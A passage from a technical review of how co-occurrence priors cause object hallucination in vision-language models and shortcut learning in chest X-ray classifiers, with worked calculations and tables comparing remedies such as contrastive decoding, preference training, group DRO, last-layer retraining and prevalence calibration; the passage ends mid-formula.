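Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced repetition of the false number by only 2 to 6 points. Disabling the chosen heads also made the models less likely to repeat a wrong colour that the prompt gave for an object. The rate of repetition fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

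These heads seem to belong to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads. The top two are in the first layer, where Rudman and colleagues think the false number enters, before the model has done much to combine text and image.

The last column is the most informative about the co-occurrence prior. POPE's questions mention an object without claiming that it is there, and disabling the heads hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. The heads copy claims from the prompt, so the errors on POPE probably come from elsewhere in the model. Overall accuracy could hide a drop in false reports if the model also missed more objects, but the changes are at most one point.

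Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared the two kinds of error on the same images. For each image, they chose an absent object strongly associated with the visible ones, using a measure that corrects for how common each object is. They asked whether the object was present, then asked a question that assumes it was, such as which logo is on the batter's cap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the second question, a correct answer rejects the false assumption.

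| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Associated absent object | Absent object taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues infer from the first two columns that the vision encoders are good enough, and attribute the lower scores for associated objects to learned co-occurrence. However, a cap is harder to reject at a baseball game than a statue, because it is small and resembles a helmet, so an encoder could correctly reject the statue but fail to reject the cap. Missing labels may also account for some of the errors, since programs decided which objects were absent.

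*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies object hallucination with activation patching, an intervention that copies a component's output from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. In five models with different designs, the researchers identified one group of components that supports answers based on the image and another that promotes hallucinations. Suppressing the second group reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give that particular components cause false reports. To link these components to co-occurrence, an experimenter would have to suppress them on photographs with and without the object that usually accompanies the hallucinated one, and see whether false reports fall mainly when that object is present.

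## Trials of methods that weaken the prior in general-purpose models

If a co-occurrence prior causes hallucinations, weakening it should reduce them. A trial supports the causal claim only if the model still recognises the objects that are in the image, because a model that answers "no" more often will also hallucinate less.

The odds equation can be used to distinguish a weaker co-occurrence prior from a general lean towards "no". For example, a model might give odds of 2 to 1 for a keyboard on a dim desk with a monitor, and 1 to 8 on an equally dim desk without a monitor, so the monitor multiplies the odds by 16. A general lean towards "no" might halve both odds, which leaves this factor at 16. A weaker prior might lower the odds on the desk with the monitor to 1 to 2 and leave the other desk unchanged, which cuts the factor to 4. Calculating the factor requires the rate of "yes" answers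 with and without the companion object, but most trials of remedies report only overall rates.

### Changing the prompt

Hosseini and colleagues report both rates for three changes to the prompt. In one, the model describes the image before it answers the question about the object, and the table compares this with asking directly. The percentages are averages over objects, and the companion factors are calculated from them. The false and correct answers come from two different collections of photographs.

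| Model | Prompt | False "yes", with / without companion | Companion factor | Correct "yes", with / without companion | Companion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | question only | 9.5 / 1.2 | 8.6 | 98.1 / 91.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | description first | 4.0 / 0.4 | 10.4 | 95.2 / 82.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | question only | 11.0 / 2.2 | 5.5 | 95.1 / 84.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | description first | 7.6 / 3.1 | 2.6 | 95.2 / 84.4 | 3.7 |
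| LLaVA-v1.6 | question only | 12.5 / 2.1 | 6.7 | 91.4 / 85.2 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | description first | 5.6 / 0.8 | 7.4 | 89.3 / 72.0 | 3.2 |

When Qwen2-VL described the image first, its false reports fell by more than half, but it also missed many more objects that lacked their usual companions. The companion factor hardly changed, so the model became more reluctant to say "yes" in general. Missed objects increased even more for LLaVA-v1.6. A model may leave an object in an unusual place out of its description and then answer in line with that description.

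Llama-3.2 is the exception. Its factor for false reports fell by half and its recognition barely changed, which is roughly what a weaker prior would produce. However, its factor for objects that were present did not fall. Also, with error rates this low, a few answers can change a factor considerably.

Taking a majority vote over several wordings of the question helped a little in all three models and did not reduce recognition. It lowered false reports with the companion from 9.5% to 8.6% in Qwen2-VL and from 11.0% to 7.5% in Llama-3.2, but the companion factors changed little. With the third prompt, an instruction to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, false reports with the companion rose to 16.4% in Qwen2-VL, 15.1% in Llama-3.2 and 24.6% in LLaVA-v1.6.

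### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the model unchanged and corrects its scores as it writes. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the image and once with a distorted image or none at all. The corrected score is

s = s_image + α × (s_image − s_contrast)

where α sets the strength of the correction. A final step turns the corrected scores into probabilities. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses a distorted copy of the image for the contrast, while *NoLan* uses the text alone. When α is 1, the new probability of each word is proportional to the square of its probability with the image, divided by its probability without it.

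Suppose a model has written "a plate of broccoli and a" and is choosing between three words:

| Next word | Probability with image | Probability without image | Square ÷ probability without image | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 50% | 70% | 0.36 | 18% |
| carrot | 40% | 10% | 1.60 | 80% |
| cup | 10% | 20% | 0.05 | 2% |

The image made "carrot" four times as likely and "fork" less likely, so the correction favours "carrot". It would also remove "fork" if the picture contained one that was hard to see.

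This works when the text creates the expectation, but less well when a visible companion object does. In the dim desk example, the model's odds of a keyboard are 4 to 3. If the text had already mentioned a monitor, the odds without the image might be 4 to 1. The corrected odds would then be (4/3)² ÷ 4 = 4/9, and the probability of a keyboard would drop from 57% to 31%. But a question such as "Is there a keyboard in the image?" doesn't mention the monitor. If the odds without the image are even, the corrected odds are (4/3)² = 16/9, and the probability rises to 64%. The monitor's influence comes from the image, so the correction amplifies it along with the rest of the visual evidence.

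*NoLan* has two versions. NoLan-Base sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus applies a stronger correction when the answers with and without the image are similar, because *NoLan* found that similarity goes with errors. Its rule is

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

where γ is the average of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the answers, one in each direction. This keeps α between 0.8 and 1.6. In practice, the rule seems to make little distinction between right and wrong answers. With the average divergences that *NoLan* reports for LLaVA-1.5-7B, α comes to about 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones.

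The table shows error rates, in percent, on POPE's MSCOCO questions before and after NoLan-Plus. The rates were calculated from the published precision and recall. The companions are the absent objects from the adversarial setting.

| Model | False "yes", random objects | False "yes", companions | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2 → 2.1 | 14.8 → 9.1 | 27.2 → 23.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.9 → 3.3 | 13.5 → 10.9 | 26.5 → 19.3 |
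| InstructBLIP-7B | 17.8 → 2.9 | 27.3 → 9.5 | 20.8 → 25.8 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.5 → 4.4 | 22.6 → 16.1 | 23.8 → 17.8 |

Three of the four models made fewer errors of both kinds, so a tendency to answer "no" cannot explain their results. A weaker co-occurrence prior is not a good explanation either, because it should reduce false reports most for companions, but in every model they fell proportionally more for random objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, false reports fell by about two thirds for random objects and by less than 40% for companions.

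Part of the gain in *NoLan* probably comes from its baseline, direct sampling, which picks each answer at random in proportion to its probability. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 30% therefore says "yes" in 30% of attempts. If the odds without the image are even, a correction with α = 1 squares the odds of "yes" and lowers this to 16%. Always choosing the more probable answer would lower it to zero without any contrast. The assumption of even odds roughly holds on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which said "yes" to about 48% of the questions without the image. A comparison with a baseline that always picks the more probable answer would show how much the contrast contributes.

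VCD also did poorly when other researchers tested it on companions. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE's adversarial questions from 77.6% to 81.3%. But on POPEv2, where the object in question is covered and the scene still suits it, the share of correct "no" answers rose only from 49.0% to 49.2%. The share of false object mentions in captions stayed at about 25%.

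### Removing directions tied to text

*When Language Overwrites Vision* changes the image vectors instead of the word scores. The researchers collected the vectors of words in training captions and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. They then removed the top few directions from the vector v of each image patch:

v_new = v − Σᵢ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ

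Here m is the mean of the caption vectors and each kᵢ is a direction of length 1. In two dimensions, with m = (1, 1) and k = (1, 0), the patch vector (5, 2) becomes (1, 2), and (3, 7) becomes (1, 7). All patches then have the same first coordinate, so the language model can no longer use that coordinate to tell them apart.

The table compares this method with VCD on captions, in percent.

| Model | Method | CHAIRi | Real objects named |
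|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 10.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VCD | 8.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | directions removed | 8.2 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 15.8 | 77.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | 15.4 | 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | directions removed | 13.0 | 75.1 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the directions reduced false mentions without increasing omissions. VCD reduced false mentions by a similar amount, but it also lowered mentions of real objects by six points. In LLaVA-1.5, some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects.

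The paper also tests this method on its photographs of dining tables without the objects that usually appear with them. Removing the directions cut false mentions of these objects by more than half on average, compared with about a fifth for false mentions in ordinary captions. This suggests that the method particularly affects mentions of objects that usually appear together, although a fair test would also measure how often the altered model mentions cups that really are on the table.

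Clearer visual evidence may explain this better than a weaker prior. The method removes the same few directions from every image, and these directions are similar across different sets of captions. So few directions could hardly store thousands of pairings, such as monitors with keyboards. When the researchers translated the vectors of single patches into their most probable words, they got commas and articles from the unaltered model, and "bench" and "refrigerator" from the altered one.

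In a second version, the researchers removed the top two directions while fine-tuning the layer that connects image and language. Qwen2.5-VL's captions for aerial and satellite images then scored 74.7, compared with 72.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. A language model scored each caption on how well it matched a reference, so the scores do not separate false mentions from omissions.

### Unlearning false phrases

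*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* attributes object hallucination to the language modelling head. Its method, Obliviate, retrains only that layer, which holds about 2% of the model's parameters. The model generates new captions for images from its own training data, and a program compares these with the original captions and extracts the phrases that introduce absent objects, such as "and a dining table". This gave 12,000 captions with false phrases for LLaVA-1.5, while the other models used 2,000.

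Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_AR + α × L_DB

- L_AR = −Σ log p(each word of the correct training text)
- L_DB = Σ log p(each false phrase, given the image, the instruction and the preceding words)

Reducing a false phrase's probability from 20% to 2% lowers L_DB by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. L_DB has no lower limit, so training on it alone would damage the model's ability to write. L_AR counteracts this because it rises whenever correct text becomes less probable.

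The table shows the results on POPEv2, in percent. The paper does not report the share of visible objects missed after training, but it can be calculated from the other published figures. The last column estimates what the rate of false "yes" answers would be if training had only raised the model's threshold for answering "yes". The estimate assumes that the model answers "yes" when an internal score exceeds this threshold, and that the scores for visible and covered objects follow normal curves of equal width. The error rates before training determine the distance between the curves. The share of visible objects missed after training then determines the new threshold, which gives the estimate.

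| Model | False "yes", object covered | Visible objects missed | False "yes" if only the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 15.8 | 4.6 → 18.0 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.0 → 22.6 | 5.6 → 16.2 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8 → 20.0 | 7.2 → 14.2 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 34.2 → 29.6 | 5.6 → 8.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8 → 8.4 | 11.6 → 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 7.8 | 13.1 |
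| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8 → 9.6 | 5.4 → 15.0 | 17.5 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a higher threshold for answering "yes" would account for about 28 of the 35 points by which false reports fell. It would account for nearly all of the fall in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and in LLaVA-NeXT-13B it would have produced a larger fall than the one observed. The two larger Qwen2-VL models improved more than a higher threshold would explain. Qwen2-VL-2B, the only model that had leaned towards "no", shifted towards "yes" and made more false reports after training.

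POPEv2 cannot distinguish a higher threshold for answering "yes" from a weaker prior, so the prior may still have weakened. The scene suits the object in both versions of each photograph, so a weaker prior would also make "yes" less likely whether the object is visible or covered. But retraining the head can easily produce a general shift toward "no", because the head uses the same weights to choose between "yes" and "no" for every object.

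The caption results are also weaker than we would expect if Obliviate removed the prior. The training targets false phrases in captions. The share of false mentions fell from 25.1% to 18.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 9.8% to 9.4% in Qwen2-VL-7B, although that model's false "yes" answers more than halved. The paper does not report how many real objects the captions still named. LLaVA-NeXT-7B also improved at identifying colours and reading text, tasks that have little to do with which objects appear together.

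### Training on images without the expected object

Changing the training data is an older idea. In 2022, Biten, Gómez and Karatzas altered the co-occurrence statistics that captioning systems learned from. *NoLan* argues that such methods are hard to extend to large vision-language models, which behave differently from the small models of that time.

HII-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, has the same aim but uses fewer images. A detector finds an object in a photograph and a program masks it, and these two steps repeat until the detector finds nothing. The model then describes the masked photograph ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the masked object, the image goes into the training set. For each image, the model also writes alternative sentences that follow the same opening. After "The image shows a desk with a monitor", one sentence might mention a lamp that the detector confirms,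 and another might mention a keyboard that it cannot find. The sentence with the lamp becomes the preferred one, and the sentence with the keyboard becomes the rejected one.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only such pairs. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected sentence, the loss for one pair is

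L = −log σ(β × log r⁺ − β × log r⁻)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and Yang and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred sentence becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

The table gives the results in percent. The last two columns come from the edited photographs described earlier, a separate set of about 800.

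| Model | CHAIRi, ordinary captions | Masked object in description | "Yes" to masked object when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.0 → 2.5 | 68.6 → 18.8 | 52.2 → 28.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23.0 → 1.7 | 67.9 → 17.5 | 69.5 → 43.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 8.6 → 1.7 | 59.0 → 15.5 | 4.1 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5 → 2.5 | 58.0 → 20.0 | 11.5 → 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 → 1.6 | 47.0 → 17.4 | 3.6 → 2.2 |

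These are the largest reductions of any method here, but the paper doesn't measure how many real objects the models stopped mentioning. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a woman in a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a microwave, bottles, a potted plant and a chair. After training, it mentioned the woman, some jars and a stove. The training could encourage such omissions, since a real cup that the detector misses counts as a hallucination. Scores on general question-answering tests changed little, but those tests don't require complete descriptions. Lee's early-stopping test would show how much of the improvement comes from mentioning less.

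A control experiment provides better evidence about the prior. Yang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on images in which they had masked objects at random, without checking whether the model hallucinated them. CHAIRi still fell to 3.6%, so nearly all the improvement in ordinary captions came from the preference training, not the choice of images. The choice mattered more on the edited photographs, where random masking reduced mentions of the masked object to 37.2% and false "yes" answers to 40.3%, compared with 18.8% and 28.1% for the chosen images.

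Both versions of the training use masked images, so the difference can't be explained by the model learning that a mask means a missing object. Training against objects that the model expects in a scene evidently has an additional effect. The comparison may understate this effect, because random masking sometimes removes expected objects too. It also doesn't isolate the influence of the scene, because the chosen images include any hallucination that survives masking, even if it comes from something that resembles the object. Masking equally hard objects that the model would not expect in the scene would separate these causes.

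Yang and colleagues also added the edited images to SENTINEL, an existing preference-training method. They trained the model to make a correct caption more probable for the original photograph and less probable for the version without the object. Mentions of the masked object fell to 8.6%, and the share of ordinary captions with a hallucination fell to 1.5%. They acknowledge that this training makes a model's captions shorter and the model less likely to describe details, because it also penalises the parts of the caption that are still true of the edited image.

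### Disagreements between comparisons

The developers of one method usually run the comparisons with its rivals, and results for the same rival can differ widely between papers. Two papers tested POVID, another preference-training method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same caption benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 52.7% to 33.4%. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* reported a rise from 46.7% to 48.1%. The different starting values suggest that the two groups generated captions differently, which can change CHAIR scores considerably.

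## Experiments on shortcuts in medical image classifiers

Co-occurrence priors are simpler to study in medical image classifiers than in models that describe photographs. A classifier takes an X-ray and outputs one probability for each finding, without using a language model. Researchers often know which features appear alongside a finding and might mislead the classifier, and they can label those features in the test images. In this field, the problem is usually called shortcut learning.

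### Patients with and without a chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier trained on hospital images may learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. The classifier would recognise patients who have already been treated and miss untreated ones, who are in more danger.

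Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs of this in NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing classifier built on DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether they had a drain, so the team could score the two subgroups separately.

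They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random image without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects performance on treated patients.

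Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the classifier's positive results were correct for the subgroup with drains, compared with 60% for the subgroup without. This comparison is less informative because the subgroup without drains is a quarter of the size. If the classifier found both kinds of pneumothorax equally often, and both calculations included the same number of false alarms, 90% for the larger subgroup would imply 69% for the smaller one.

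Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on CheXpert, the X-ray collection labelled by Irvin and colleagues. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the average AUC over three training runs.

| Pneumothoraces in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 | NIH-CXR14, 4,000 | NIH-CXR14, 24,000 |
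|---|---|---|---|---|
| all with a drain | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| half with a drain | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| none with a drain | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

More training data improved every score but hardly narrowed the gap between patients with and without drains. The gap was about twice as large on NIH-CXR14, which comes from a different hospital.

However, neither study shows that the drain itself raised the scores. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal on its own, so the cases without drains may be harder to see. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' tests also include no patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, such as someone whose drain removes fluid. Falsely reporting a pneumothorax in such a patient would be like hallucinating a keyboard next to a real monitor, but the published gaps concern missed findings.

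### What a rule that reads only the drain would score

Suppose that 75% of patients with a pneumothorax and 25% of patients without one have a drain. A rule that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain would be right for 75% of patients in each group. The table shows how the rule's accuracy changes when the drains are distributed differently.

| Test images | Drains among 100 with pneumothorax | Drains among 100 without | Correct answers | Accuracy |
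|---|---|---|---|---|
| same pattern as in training | 75 | 25 | 75 + 75 | 75% |
| drains balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 + 50 | 50% |
| pattern reversed | 25 | 75 | 25 + 25 | 25% |

In all three tests, the rule misses every untreated pneumothorax, so its accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst (worst-group accuracy) is always 0%. Researchers usually form four subgroups here, based on the presence or absence of a drain and of a pneumothorax.

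A classifier that also examines the lung can do better than this rule, but the drain is still useful evidence in images like these. The odds of a pneumothorax are 3 to 1 for patients with a drain and 1 to 3 for patients without one, a ninefold difference. As with keyboards and monitors, ordinary training rewards the model for using this evidence.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collect a dataset. Drains and pneumothoraces occur together because doctors treat pneumothoraces with drains, so collecting more images from ordinary hospital care would not remove the association. But the association does not hold when a patient first arrives, before anyone has inserted a drain, which is when a classifier would be most useful.

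### Balancing the groups in training

The simplest remedy is to change how much each group counts in training. Suppose a training set of 2,000 X-rays follows the 75% and 25% pattern:

- 750 with a pneumothorax and a drain
- 250 with a pneumothorax and no drain
- 250 with a drain and no pneumothorax
- 750 with neither

Subsampling keeps 250 images from each group and discards half of the data. Reweighting keeps every image but counts those from the two small groups three times. Either way, the odds of a pneumothorax become even whether or not there is a drain, so the drain alone no longer helps to predict the label.

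Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. In Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, training instead looks for the model weights θ that minimise

R(θ) = max over groups g of [average loss of θ on group g]

If the average losses in the four groups are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, then R(θ) is 0.9. Training reduces the loss in that group until another group has the highest loss.

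Group DRO, which trains a network to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group, can fail in large networks because they can memorise their training images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to minimise, even if the network does badly on new images from one group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of portraits in which fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they stopped training early, before the network had memorised the images, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with group DRO, and average accuracy was 94.6% and 91.8% respectively.

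Subsampling, reweighting and group DRO all require a drain label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one classifier, then training a second with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. If the first classifier relies on drains, its errors should include many untreated pneumothoraces. Researchers still need group labels for a smaller validation set to choose JTT's settings.

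### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a classifier that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features as well. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, every waterbird in the training images was over water and every landbird over land. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images with other combinations of bird and background, but 94% with the birds on a plain grey background. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

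They train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small, separate set of images in which all groups are equally common. To use more of the data, they fit the new layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table compares the methods on CelebA and on the usual version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training birds match their background. Accuracies are percentages, and each group's weight in the mean is its share of the training data.

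| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group / mean | CelebA, worst group / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| JTT | validation images, to choose settings | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Subsampling | all images | 89.1 / not given | 85.6 / not given |
| Group DRO | all images | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation images, to fit the layer | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

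Retraining the last layer worked about as well as group DRO and needed far fewer group labels. Every method with a published mean accuracy lowered it, by 2 to 7 points. Some loss is expected, because the background helps to identify birds in data like the training set.

The method's results were less convincing in a medical test. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, while none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

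| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

On images without a patch, the retrained classifier found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. A lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have the same effect. By the normal-curve calculation used earlier for Obliviate, retraining did not make the classifier better at separating malignant lesions from benign ones. Balancing the groups also removed an imbalance in the original training data, which had over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones.

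The patch also seems to have had little to do with the missed cancers. Before retraining, the classifier found about 65% of the malignant lesions whether or not the image had a patch. The 98.6% it found after retraining may also be misleading, because the new layer could have learned to recognise pasted patches, which appeared only in malignant images. Le and colleagues found that the retrained classifier relied on patches to some extent. Some of its units responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can give such a unit less weight, but it cannot separate the unit's response to lesions from its response to patches.

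### Learning features from another diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, reversed the order in which the network is trained on balanced and skewed data. They first trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia on data without the skew that concerned them. They then froze everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and trained that layer to recognise heart failure on skewed data. The idea is that features learned for pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs, also help to recognise heart failure, and that the shortcut does not improve the network's predictions while it learns those features.

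In the main test, the heart-failure patients in the training data were mostly over 63, while the test data had no such skew. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77), and the two-stage method reached 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The method requires data for a related diagnosis without the same skew, but it does not need the ages of the heart-failure patients. It is not guaranteed to work, because the pneumonia features may contain information about age that the last layer can use.

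### Prevalence calibration

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat the shortcut as a problem of prior odds. They point out that ordinary training adjusts a classifier's probabilities to how common the disease is among patients with a drain and among patients without one. Their remedy is to adjust both groups to the same prevalence. If π_g is the share of patients in group g who have a pneumothorax, and π* is a reference share for both groups, then

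new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

With the 75% and 25% pattern and π* = 50%, this divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for patients without one. For example:

| Patient | Evidence from the lung | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 2 to 1 against | 60% | 33% |
| No drain, pneumothorax | 2 to 1 in favour | 40% | 67% |

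The correction replaces the prior odds in Bayes' rule with even odds and leaves the evidence from the lung unchanged. At a 50% threshold, both patients then receive the correct diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each drain group on validation images, weighted so that half the patients in each group count as having a pneumothorax. The classifier stays the same, but applying the right curve requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Their alternative, score matching, needs drain labels only during training. It adds a penalty if the average score differs between patients with and without drains, calculated separately for patients who have a pneumothorax and those who don't.

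Kina and Petersen trained their classifiers on CheXpert images with the 75% and 25% pattern. They kept two medical image encoders frozen, MedImageInsight and the MedGemma project's MedSigLIP. The aligned test compares images that show both a pneumothorax and a drain with images that show neither. The misaligned test compares images that show a pneumothorax but no drain with images that show a drain but no pneumothorax. A classifier that relied only on the drain would have an AUC of 1 on the aligned test and 0 on the misaligned test.

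| Encoder | Method | Aligned AUC | Misaligned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet-121 | last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet-121 | recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | ordinary training | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP | last layer retrained | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| MedSigLIP | score matching | 0.681 | 0.857 |
| MedSigLIP | recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
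| MedImageInsight | ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight | last layer retrained | 0.747 | 0.689 |
| MedImageInsight | score matching | 0.773 | 0.890 |
| MedImageInsight | recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |

For all three encoders, recalibration raised the misaligned AUC more than last-layer retraining did. Recalibration only shifts one drain group's scores relative to the other's, so the ordinary DenseNet classifier must already have contained information about the lung. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that a shortcut does not stop a network from learning the right features.

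A rough calculation suggests that the DenseNet classifier did not rely on the drain more than its training data justified. If the lung alone provides enough evidence for an AUC of 0.73, and the log odds from that evidence follow normal distributions, then Bayes' rule with prior odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 gives AUCs of about 0.99 on the aligned test and 0.12 on the misaligned test. These are close to the observed 0.995 and 0.226.

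The gain comes with worse performance on data like the training set. The paper does not report the AUC among patients with the same drain status, but if it is also 0.73, recalibration would lower the overall AUC on such data from about 0.85 to 0.73. With MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, the recalibrated classifiers also did much better on the misaligned test than on the aligned one. The correction may have gone too far, so that the classifiers now treat a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax.

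The test set has only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. An AUC of 0.73 from 25 images of each kind has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. Recalibration also did best on a second X-ray dataset, SIIM-ACR, where ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.991 on the aligned test and 0.496 on the misaligned one.

### An agent that names the shortcut

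Reweighting cannot work if every patient with a pneumothorax in the training data has a drain and no other patient does, because two of the four groups are then empty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied this extreme case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They used 1,152 CheXpert images, one per patient, of which 576 showed a pneumothorax with a drain and 576 showed neither. The classifier was a single linear layer on RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder for chest X-rays.

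To find the shortcut, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the encoder's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best distinguished images with a pneumothorax from the rest. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and scored it from 0 to 10, without access to drain labels. When the prompt was about whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, 24 features scored at least 8. A more general prompt, about whether a feature marked something other than evidence of a pneumothorax, selected 38 features, including some that responded to heart-monitor leads, text and image borders.

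The researchers next used the selected features to score 600 other images. Among images with a pneumothorax, they compared the 40% with the highest scores to the 40% with the lowest, and they did the same among images without one. The average difference gave a direction v in the encoder's vectors that represents the suspected shortcut. They trained the classifier with an additional penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of ν²

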